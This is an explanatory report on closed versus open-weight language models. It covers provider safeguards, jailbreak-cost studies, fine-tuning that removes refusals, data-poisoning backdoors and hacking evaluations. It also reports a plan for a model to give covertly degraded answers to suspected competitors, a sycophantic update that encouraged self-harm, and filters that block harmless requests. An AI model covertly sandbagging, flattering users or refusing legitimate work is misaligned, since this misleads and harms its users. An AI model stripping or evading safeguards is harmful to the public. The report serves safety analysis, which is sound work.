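# Closed commercial language models or open-weight models: safety, energy use and corporate incentives compared

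## What separates a mainstream model from an open-weight model?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one short piece at a time. The best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. People use these through a website, an app or an API (a way for one program to send requests to another), while the models stay on servers that the companies control. Other developers publish their models as files that anyone can download and run without asking permission. Examples include GLM and Kimi, from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot AI, and the models from DeepSeek and France's Mistral.

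People disagree about whether closed commercial models are preferable to open-weight ones, citing safety, energy use and the companies involved. The dispute is muddled, partly because people use "closed", "commercial" and "big tech" as if they meant the same thing.

### Weights, and what people do with them

Developers publish an open-weight model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, but keep a closed model's weights private. A model can have trillions of weights. *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for Moonshot AI's best model, lists 2.8 trillion.

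Training sets the weights, which start out as random numbers. The training program has the model predict the next token (a piece of text, often a word or part of one), compares the prediction with what came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds reward good answers to requests, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some of them. Inference is running the finished model to get a reply. The computer turns the user's words into numbers, uses the weights to calculate the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Inference doesn't change the weights. Every reply adds to the cost of inference, whereas a developer pays for a training run once.

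Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour, usually with far less data and computing power than the original training. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes cheaper variants such as low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra numbers and leaves the original ones unchanged, though the results are sometimes worse. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, which is why so much of the safety argument concerns who holds the weights.

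An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets others use the model only through a service. "Mainstream model" here means a closed model that a large commercial developer offers as a service. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most open-weight releases are less open than the older term "open source" implies, because nobody outside the developer can rebuild the model from scratch without the training data and code.

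### From a chat window to a machine of one's own

The provider of a closed chat service runs the whole system, so it receives the prompts and can filter them or suspend an account. It can also replace or withdraw the model, sometimes without notice. Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them through the API but keep the resulting weights.

Using an open-weight model on somebody else's servers feels much like using a closed one. A person who types a question into Moonshot's Kimi website sends it to Moonshot, just as a ChatGPT user sends one to OpenAI, and the public weights don't make that conversation any more private. The customer can, however, switch providers and keep the same model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) names seven platforms that offered the model from its first day.

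Self-hosting means running the model on hardware that the user or organisation owns or rents. This gives the most control, because the version stays fixed, the prompts stay in-house, and no one else can cut off access. It can also be expensive. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that DeepSeek v3, a leading model of early 2025, needed eight Nvidia H200 chips at roughly $32,000 each, or $256,000 before the cost of servers. Kimi K3.1 Pro is larger. At one byte per weight it fills 2.8 terabytes, so just holding it in memory would take about twenty of those chips, or some $640,000 at the same prices. Other models are cheaper to run. Meta says that two top-end Apple desktop computers can run its Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion of them to produce each token. Smaller models run on a laptop. Anyone can download the best open-weight model, but only people who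 can buy or rent expensive hardware can run it.

Developers of fully open models publish the training data and code along with the weights. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) gives as examples Olmo from the research institute Ai2, Pythia from EleutherAI and SmolLM from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Nvidia's Nemotron is slightly less open because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of the training data. Researchers value these models because they can trace a behaviour back to the training text that produced it. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

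Downloadable models can also come with licence conditions. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, which lets people modify and sell the model. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million, and Meta's licence has a similar clause. Some licences also prohibit certain uses. According to Lambert, courts have tested little of this. Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms stop determined users, and cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models in breach of the licence.

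### Closed, commercial and large are three different properties

In 2026, open-weight models come from large corporations as well as from volunteers and small laboratories. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers can download it from Hugging Face or pay to use it on Amazon's cloud. OpenAI, the company most people associate with closed AI, published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Meta opened Muse Spark in October 2026, but *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) notes that the company is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

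The developers that people think of as "open" also run businesses. Z.ai and DeepSeek sell access to hosted models. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and paid API in October, and its consumer brand, Kimi, promised in the announcement to release the weights by 4 November. For about two weeks, the weights of the world's best "open-weight" model were not public. Mistral also released a hosted preview of its trillion-parameter Large 4 first, then the weights later the same month.

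Price doesn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of model either. In early 2025 the gap was wide between DeepSeek v3, which Solaiman and colleagues listed at $1.10 per million output tokens, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at $15, but Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B cost $16. By October 2026 Moonshot was charging $10 for K3.1 Pro, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

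Objections to large corporations apply to both Amazon's Ergo and Gemini, but only Ergo is open to objections about publishing weights.

### Who leads in late 2026

Closed models lead overall. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in mid-November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5.

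Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, leads the open-weight group. For most of the year, nearly all its open-weight rivals were also Chinese. In September, the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) named only rare exceptions among the largest and best, such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Inkling from the American start-up Thinking Machines. Muse Spark Open, Mistral Large 4 and Ergo have been released since.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common scale. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The measure leaves out models that closed developers have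 built but not released, so the distance to the real frontier is probably longer.

"About three months" is a fair summary of the average gap between closed and open-weight models, but in the table of scores that Amazon (2026) published alongside Ergo, the difference between the best model of each kind varies enormously from row to row.

| Test | Best open-weight score | Best closed score |
|---|---|---|
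| DeepSWE (coding) | 77.9, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 75.2, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 73.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 76.4, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private coding tasks) | 65.4, Ergo | 85.3, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (research workflows) | 35.7, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 70.2, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private long tasks) | 20.5, Ergo | 72.6, Claude Fable 5.2 |

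Coding tests alone span most of that range. The two groups are about level on DeepSWE and on another public test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, but on a third, FrontierSWE v2, the best closed model scores 69.9 and the best open-weight one 31.5. Closed models are also far ahead on long tasks and scientific work. Amazon had an interest in the results of its own tests, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar pattern. When it rebuilt its index in October, the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. The new version draws 60% of its weight from tests with private questions or withheld answers. Developers of open-weight models may have tuned them to the public tests, or the new tasks may be harder and reveal differences that the old ones missed. The firm changed the tests' privacy and difficulty at the same time, so its figures are consistent with either explanation.

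The same index shows how much the three-month figure depends on one company, Moonshot. On 27 October, before Moonshot had published its weights, the best downloadable models scored 32, compared with 58 for the leader and 36 for Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model.

### Three decisions

Asking whether closed models are preferable could mean asking which model a person should use, which one an organisation should adopt, or whether a government should encourage or limit the release of weights. The same facts can lead to different answers to these three questions.

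An individual's choice of model affects the quality of the answers, the monthly bill, who receives the conversations, and which protections are built into the service. It has almost no effect on misuse. If a teacher cancels a Kimi subscription and buys Claude instead, existing copies of GLM and Kimi remain, and attackers can still download both. A large enough boycott might eventually reduce what a developer can spend on its next model, but one cancelled subscription will not. So even if open weights are dangerous, that danger is hardly a reason for this teacher to switch.

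An organisation has more at stake, since it handles other people's data and may use enough AI to make its own hardware worthwhile. MIT Sloan quotes the researcher Nagle as saying that a company can keep its data on its own servers by running an open model there, so some managers' fear that the model will expose private data is a misconception. According to the same article, concerns about reliability, regulation or security may be easier to resolve with a closed model. A company that self-hosts also has to do work that a provider would otherwise do, including maintaining and securing the machines and arranging any monitoring it wants for abuse.

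Only the government's decision directly affects what attackers can download, and even that effect is limited. Washington could stop Meta and Amazon from publishing weights, but not Moonshot in China, and no law can call back copies that people already have. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, therefore argues that a ban would merely leave the field to Chinese developers. Hedlin cites a British government estimate that open-weight models trail by four to seven months in cyberattack skills, and wants the US to commit tens of billions of dollars to safer American ones. Others disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce.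 Özcan and colleagues would require the developer to produce credible evidence of safety first.

It would therefore be consistent for a hospital to sensibly run GLM on its own servers while the country's health minister believes that Z.ai should never have published it.

### The claims in dispute

*Media Monitor* (2026) relays an argument for closed models from MIT Technology Review, that a company such as Anthropic can screen requests for signs of hacking or weapons work and shut down accounts, while a downloaded model has no such filter and nobody can revoke it. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a December 2026 essay in the Journal of Democracy, argues instead that open weights allow activists to fight authoritarian governments and that the top AI companies are trying to hold them back. Defenders of the large developers say that a firm with customers and a reputation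 to lose has reason to be careful. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, in a remark collected by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accuses companies of exaggerating the danger to burden open competitors with licensing rules. Large providers are also said to use less electricity per reply than a machine serving one person, because they answer thousands of people from the same chips. Critics respond that these providers' data centres do more environmental damage than this saves. Another claim is that people who give up the big companies' products stop supporting the badly paid work of labelling and screening text that went into them.

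## Which safeguards are lost when weights are published?

If someone asks a model for help breaking into a hospital's computer network, a company that runs the model as a service can stop them at several points, some before the model answers and some weeks later. Every safeguard has gaps, so developers use several and hope that one catches what another misses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) call this defence-in-depth in the *International AI Safety Report*. Publishing the weights removes most of these safeguards, because they are on the company's servers and not in the weights.

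### One request through a closed service

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, screens requests for cybersecurity misuse in two stages, according to SC Media. A probe first checks the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, for signs of misuse. A classifier (a second model trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones) then makes the final decision on whatever the probe flagged. If the classifier flags the request, the service passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of letting Fable 5 answer, and notifies the user, according to an announcement quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. For other suspicious requests, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the reply while the model is working, or in a few cases stop it entirely.

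Filters like these also block requests from people who mean no harm. Anthropic deliberately blocks harmless and low-risk requests that resemble dangerous ones, and it made this "safety margin" wider for Fable 5 than for its other models.

If a request gets past the filters, the model may still refuse, because its training rewarded it for refusing. LatchBio, a biology software company, found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model itself, while the other models it analysed depended overwhelmingly on moderation outside the model. Publishing the weights releases the trained refusals but not the filters, so two models that seem equally cautious as products could behave very differently when downloaded.

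If the request gets past that layer too, the conversation still leaves a record on an account, and the company can look for patterns and ban the user. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* counts 1.45 million banned accounts between July and December 2025. However, Anthropic also acts against people who use Claude from unsupported countries, and the total doesn't show how many of the banned users were dangerous or came back under another name.

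Monitoring matters because attackers can keep trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports a 1.4% chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra will succeed. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 for an even chance of success, and a company could notice that many such conversations on one account.

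A hospital's security staff may have a good reason to ask a model the same question as an intruder, so some companies check who is asking. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 at three levels: a default for everyone, a version with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and a more permissive version with stronger account checks. The programme is now called Daybreak Access, and OpenAI lists identity verification and hardware security keys among the things individuals should have in place. Anthropic moved to three tiers of its own in October 2026, available only to paying customers.

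Finally, the company can change the service after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) compared two runs of the same biology test on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that refusals of hazardous prompts had risen from 46% to 74%. Nearly all the refusals in the second run came from a filter in front of the model, so Google had apparently added or tightened a filter without changing the model. A company can also withdraw a model. Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 were out of service for a time in 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* covers their return.

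### The same request on a self-hosted model

Now the intruder downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a rented server. The table compares this setup with the closed service and with an open-weight model that a provider hosts.

| Safeguard | Closed service | Hosted open-weight model | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Yes, to varying degrees | Yes, unless the host runs an altered version | Present in the original download, but the owner can undo it |
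| Input and output filters | The developer's | The host's, if it has any | Only if the owner wants them |
| Monitoring and bans | Yes | The host's, but a banned customer can go to another host | None |
| Identity checks | For some sensitive abilities | If the host requires them | None |
| Later repair | Reaches every user | Reaches that host's users | Only if the owner installs it |
| Withdrawal | Ends access | Ends access through that host | Not possible |

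Trained refusal is the only one of these layers that comes with the published weights, and in current open-weight models it is often weak even before anyone tampers with it. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models on 398 biology prompts, written by specialists, that a model should refuse when they come from the general public. The most cautious closed models refused almost all of them, and the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that safeguards barely slowed the institute's evaluation of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks. The nonprofit SaferAI got no refusals from GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and risky biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it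 didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's remaining refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only make this harder. Filtering dangerous topics out of the training data lasts longer, because the model then lacks the relevant knowledge even if its refusals are removed, but it doesn't help much with skills like coding that everybody wants the model to have.

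Many published comparisons mix up the model and the service. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models locally, without filters. This is the right comparison for someone worried about a determined attacker, who would run an open-weight model that way. For a school considering buying access to GLM from a careful host, the index understates safety because it leaves out any safeguards the host adds.

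An organisation that hosts its own model can restore some of the safeguards. Mistral, for instance, has published Shieldstral, a small classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A bank could place it in front of a self-hosted model to stop customers or staff from misusing it, but an intruder running their own copy of the model has no reason to install it.

### Why a release cannot be undone

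In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch. Casper and colleagues put that model's downloads from Hugging Face at more than three million a month. The copies are on private machines in many countries, and OpenAI has no list of them and no way to reach them.

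If the official download is deleted, casual users may not bother to look for another source, and hosts may drop the model. This matters more for the biggest models, because few people can afford the hardware to run something like Kimi K3.1 Pro and most depend on a host. When a host filters and monitors the model, or stops offering it, most of the public loses easy access to an unfiltered version. But an attacker with money can rent the chips, and one with less money can look for a less careful host. Z.ai can protect GLM on its own website but can't control how it is used on other people's servers.

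The loss is permanent even if a developer later invents a much better safeguard. AISI calls the resulting risk "persistent and irreversible" where the model has dangerous abilities. Irreversibility matters far less for a model without such abilities, such as one that can only summarise emails.

### Do closed models have good safeguards?

Keeping the weights private lets a company build all the layers described above, but nothing forces it to build them well, and some companies don't.

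In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four closed models under identical conditions, looking for "universal jailbreaks" (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). A jailbreak is any technique that gets past a model's safeguards, and FAR.AI calls one universal when it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker using the same tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

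The researchers found no working attacks on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that finding one would cost more than $14,000. They found hundreds for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and breaking either model cost less than $300. For Grok, an attack that worked in every field tested cost $58, and one for hacking alone cost $24.

These prices are rough. They measure how hard a jailbreak is to find with FAR.AI's tools, and the researchers withheld some attacks. The researchers also assumed a low-effort attacker, whereas an expert found about ten times as many jailbreaks for some models. Fable 5 and Sol may therefore still have jailbreaks, even though none were found. Still, the prices differ more than two hundredfold, from $58 to $14,000, and secret weights can't explain the gap because all four companies keep theirs secret.

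FAR.AI attributes the strong results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk by Davies about AISI's tests, is consistent with this. More capable models were barely more resistant to jailbreaks than less capable ones, while the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within half a year. AISI eventually broke every model it tried. Davies also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, but that average hides exceptions among closed models, such as Grok 4.5.

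Results from November 2026 still vary by model. On Gray Swan's chemical weapons test, attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Neon succeeded in 5.7% of attempts, about four times the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra. By the same rough arithmetic as before, an attacker would need about 12 attempts for an even chance of success against Neon. Gray Swan also ran a public contest that month in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. Attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3% of attempts, and most often against a model from Nvidia's Nemotron family, at 11.4%.

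Closed developers can fix weaknesses in their models. According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belongs to a known type for which other companies already run a defence. Google and xAI could therefore install those defences on their own servers, and every user would get them at once. But the companies decide whether and when to do this. Gleave leads FAR.AI and has personal contacts at many of the developers, but according to Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they still dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable and don't promise to act.

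Central control also lets a company loosen its safeguards. Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of SecureBio's hazardous biology prompts in early October 2026 but only about 80% a month later, because xAI's filters caught fewer requests. SecureBio asks its questions plainly, without trying to get around the safeguards, so Gemini's rise from 46% to 74% after its repair is weak evidence of how it would perform against FAR.AI's attacks.

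### If closed weights get out

All of this assumes that the weights stay secret. If a thief copied the weights of Fable 5, the classifiers, bans and identity checks would stay on Anthropic's servers, and the thief would have a self-hosted model better than any open-weight one. The stolen copy might also refuse less than the public product if the product relies heavily on outside filters. The thief might keep the file private, which would limit how many people could misuse it but make the theft harder to discover.

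Restricted weights have already leaked on a small scale. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had put them on the public internet. The companies' record since then isn't especially reassuring. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of how well AI companies had kept their voluntary safety promises, which found that they did worst at securing weights. The possibility of theft only partly weakens the case for closed models, because a closed model's weights might never be stolen, whereas an open-weight model's are already public.

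### The user's own safety

Most people will never ask a model for help with a break-in. They are more likely to worry about what a model or its provider could do to them, and self-hosting addresses several of these worries better.

Monitoring reduces privacy because a provider has to process everyone's messages, including those of lawyers and patients, to catch the people misusing its model. Identity checks add to the personal information it collects. It is therefore hard for one service to offer both strong monitoring and strong privacy. Self-hosting an open-weight model avoids this problem, but using one through a hosting company does not.

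Another advantage of open weights is stability, because the provider of a closed model can change it without telling users. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, page 13 of a technical document revealed that Anthropic planned to have Fable 5 give subtly worse answers to people who seemed to be building competing AI models. This was worse than an ordinary refusal, because users might rely on the poor answers instead of looking elsewhere. Researchers were furious, and within days the company apologised and promised to make the limits visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*).

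Some changes are improvements. Between 29 October and 5 November 2026, the share of harmless or borderline biology questions that Claude Opus 5.5 answered on SecureBio's test rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while it still refused nearly all the dangerous ones. A biology teacher would welcome that, but a researcher halfway through an experiment with the model would have to start again, or at least explain why the second half of the results looks different.

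A self-hosted model doesn't change unexpectedly like this, but its faults aren't fixed automatically either. OpenAI could update GPT-4o centrally, which is how users received a harmful version and how the company later removed it. Someone who had downloaded a model with that fault would have avoided the surprise update but would have had to learn of the problem and fix it alone.

Downloaded weights can also contain undisclosed faults, such as backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, so the model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave later. Bengio and colleagues report that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can plant a backdoor, and that this number hardly depends on the size of the model. Closed models face the same danger because they also learn from huge amounts of text. Open weights carry an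 extra risk because one group may fine-tune the original, another compress it, and a third upload the result under a new name, and any of them could add a backdoor. Downloading from the original developer avoids these later additions, but not faults that were already there.

Self-hosting looks worst for children and people in crisis. A provider can add a crisis-line message, limit what younger users see, or respond when a conversation turns to suicide. It can also correct a model that handles such conversations badly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A vulnerable person using a self-hosted model has only the safeguards trained into the weights, which may include sensible advice to seek help, and any the owner remembered to add. A bare model on a family computer has no age check to identify a twelve-year-old user, and no company will notice if the conversations become alarming.

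An app built on a closed model may not have all the safeguards of the developer's own products. Anthropic checks images uploaded to its own products against databases of known child abuse material, but this doesn't establish whether another company's app built on Claude does the same. A parent choosing an app for a child would do better to ask what protections the app has than whether the model's weights are public.

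## How much misuse risk does an open-weight release add?

The marginal risk of an open-weight release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. An intruder who can't download a powerful model still has search engines, ready-made hacking tools, criminals for hire, and closed models with safeguards that can be bypassed. Releasing a model that answers alarming questions can therefore add little risk if the answers were easy to find anyway. The added risk can still be large for a model that contains no secret information if it can work through a long attack by itself, which a web page can't do.

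### Six steps and a sum

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a way to estimate marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Suppose the worry is that criminals will use a new open-weight model to break into small hospitals. Their framework has six steps:

1. Describe the threat precisely. Here, criminals use the model to get into a hospital's network, lock its files and demand a ransom.
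2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. List the existing defences, such as software updates, backups and the police.
4. Find evidence of what the open-weight model adds, compared with older tools and with closed models.
5. Work out how easily defenders could adapt to whatever is new.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed earlier research against these steps and found too little evidence to characterise the marginal risk for several threats, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also found that some researchers who seemed to disagree had examined different steps. There is far more evidence on hacking now, but people still quote a model's most harmful answer without comparing it with what existing technology already makes possible.

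A simple formula covers most of the same ground:

added harm = attempts × change in the chance of success × damage per success − harm that defenders prevent

All the numbers in this example are invented. Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on small hospitals, and each success does $500,000 of damage. A new model raises the chance of success from 2% to 3%, which means ten more successful attacks and $5 million of extra damage a year. Suppose the hospitals' security staff use the same model to find weak spots and prevent $3 million of damage a year. The release then adds $2 million of net harm. If they had prevented $6 million, the release would have reduced harm by $1 million.

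The formula holds the number of attempts constant, but a cheap and capable model could attract people who would never have tried before. If attempts also rise to 1,500, successful attacks go from 20 to 45, and the added harm after subtracting the defenders' $3 million is $9.5 million. That is almost five times the earlier answer, even though the model's skill is the same. Laboratory tests of that skill can't show how many people will decide to use it.

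The formula is also hard to apply to rare catastrophes. Suppose ten groups a year try to start a pandemic, a model raises each group's chance of success by one in 10,000, and a successful attempt would cause $1 trillion in damage. The model then adds $1 billion a year in expected harm, yet no experiment of a realistic size could detect a change of one in 10,000. Disagreements about biological risk are often about numbers like these, which nobody can measure directly.

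### OpenAI tries to make its own model dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Developers had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests, which reveals little about what attackers could do after retraining it. So in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger gpt-oss model further in biology and hacking, using OpenAI's best internal methods. They were simulating an attacker who knew how to train models and could spend over a million dollars on computing, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

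Getting rid of the refusals was easy. The retrained model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

The biology tests covered practical know-how that textbooks leave out, mistakes in laboratory protocols, and failed experiments, and they required long written answers about the stages of an attack. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the refusal tests described earlier, ran four more. The researchers tested hacking with five simulated networks and capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges out of the training so that practice would not inflate the final score.

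They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed o3. They used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the public one.

Overall, the retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both fields. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. In biology, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and lost on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at debugging laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability of downloadable models without advancing the frontier. The results contributed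 to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The researchers retrained gpt-oss but not the rival open-weight models, so they probably overstated how much it added beyond them. The comparison with o3 tends to understate the added risk, because outsiders couldn't get an o3 without refusals. If the public version's safeguards stopped most attackers, gpt-oss gave those attackers something new even though it scored lower than o3. How much this matters depends on how hard o3 is to jailbreak. OpenAI also judged its own product by its own threshold. Even so, this was a much more demanding test than counting refusals, and few developers have published anything like it.

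### When every step is small

If each open-weight release is judged only against earlier open-weight models, these models could become arbitrarily dangerous without any single release adding much risk. The lead of three to five points that gpt-oss has over DeepSeek R1 looks modest, but the next developer can use gpt-oss as its baseline, and the one after that can use the new model. If ten releases in a row each add four points, the last is forty points above the original baseline, even though no developer had to defend an increase of more than four.

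The best reported score for an open-weight model on ExploitBench more than doubled over the summer of 2026. The benchmark measures how far a model gets in building exploits, programs that use a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner doesn't want, for 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, gives June's GLM-5.2 a score of 24% and July's Kimi K3 a score of 32%. In August Z.ai announced a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen. A lenient reviewer comparing Kimi K3 only with GLM-5.2 might have called its eight-point gain marginal.

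A decent reply to this objection is that if Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 private, attackers would still have had Kimi K3, and some other developer would probably have published an equally good model before long. On this view, Z.ai is responsible only for the harm done in the months before that other model would have appeared.

That seems right for a single developer deciding about a single model. It doesn't work for a government deciding whether to allow powerful releases, because that policy affects the whole series of them. The government would have to compare the series with a world without it, or at least fix the baseline at some date, such as January 2025. It could also set an absolute limit that no release may cross, even one that adds little risk beyond earlier releases. OpenAI's "High" level is a limit of this kind because it doesn't change when a competitor publishes something.

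### How far behind are open-weight models at hacking?

Closed models have so far reached each new level of hacking skill first. While that continues, an open-weight release mainly gives attackers that skill on their own machines sooner, with no provider monitoring them. The capability lag measures how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Raschka's figure of about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro is for general ability, and most estimates for hacking are longer.

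In July 2026 AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models on 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks would suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest eight require at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

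AISI also ran the models through "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. From the two tests together, AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for the open-weight models of January to September 2025. AISI treats the network test as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. A model may also stall there because it is bad at long tasks in general, not because it is bad at hacking.

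The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude. However, V4-Pro did worse than even Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker closed model released seven months earlier, and extra runs don't help if the model always gets stuck in the same place.

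The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar figure by a different method. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places models and test questions on a single scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GLM-5.2's hacking rating was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which again makes the lag about four months.

Four months was a substantial gap because closed models had jumped ahead in April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and Anthropic gave selected organisations sole access to Claude Mythos Preview. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

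Kimi K3 partly closed this gap in July. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the entire attack in one run out of ten, while the most reliable closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI infer that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it initial access. On ExploitBench, though, it never gained full control of a target, whereas the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

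Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 capable enough at hacking to hold back its weights for two weeks, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found it close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. Mythos Preview was between four and five months old when Z.ai's delay ended. The researchers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests, using simple methods that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

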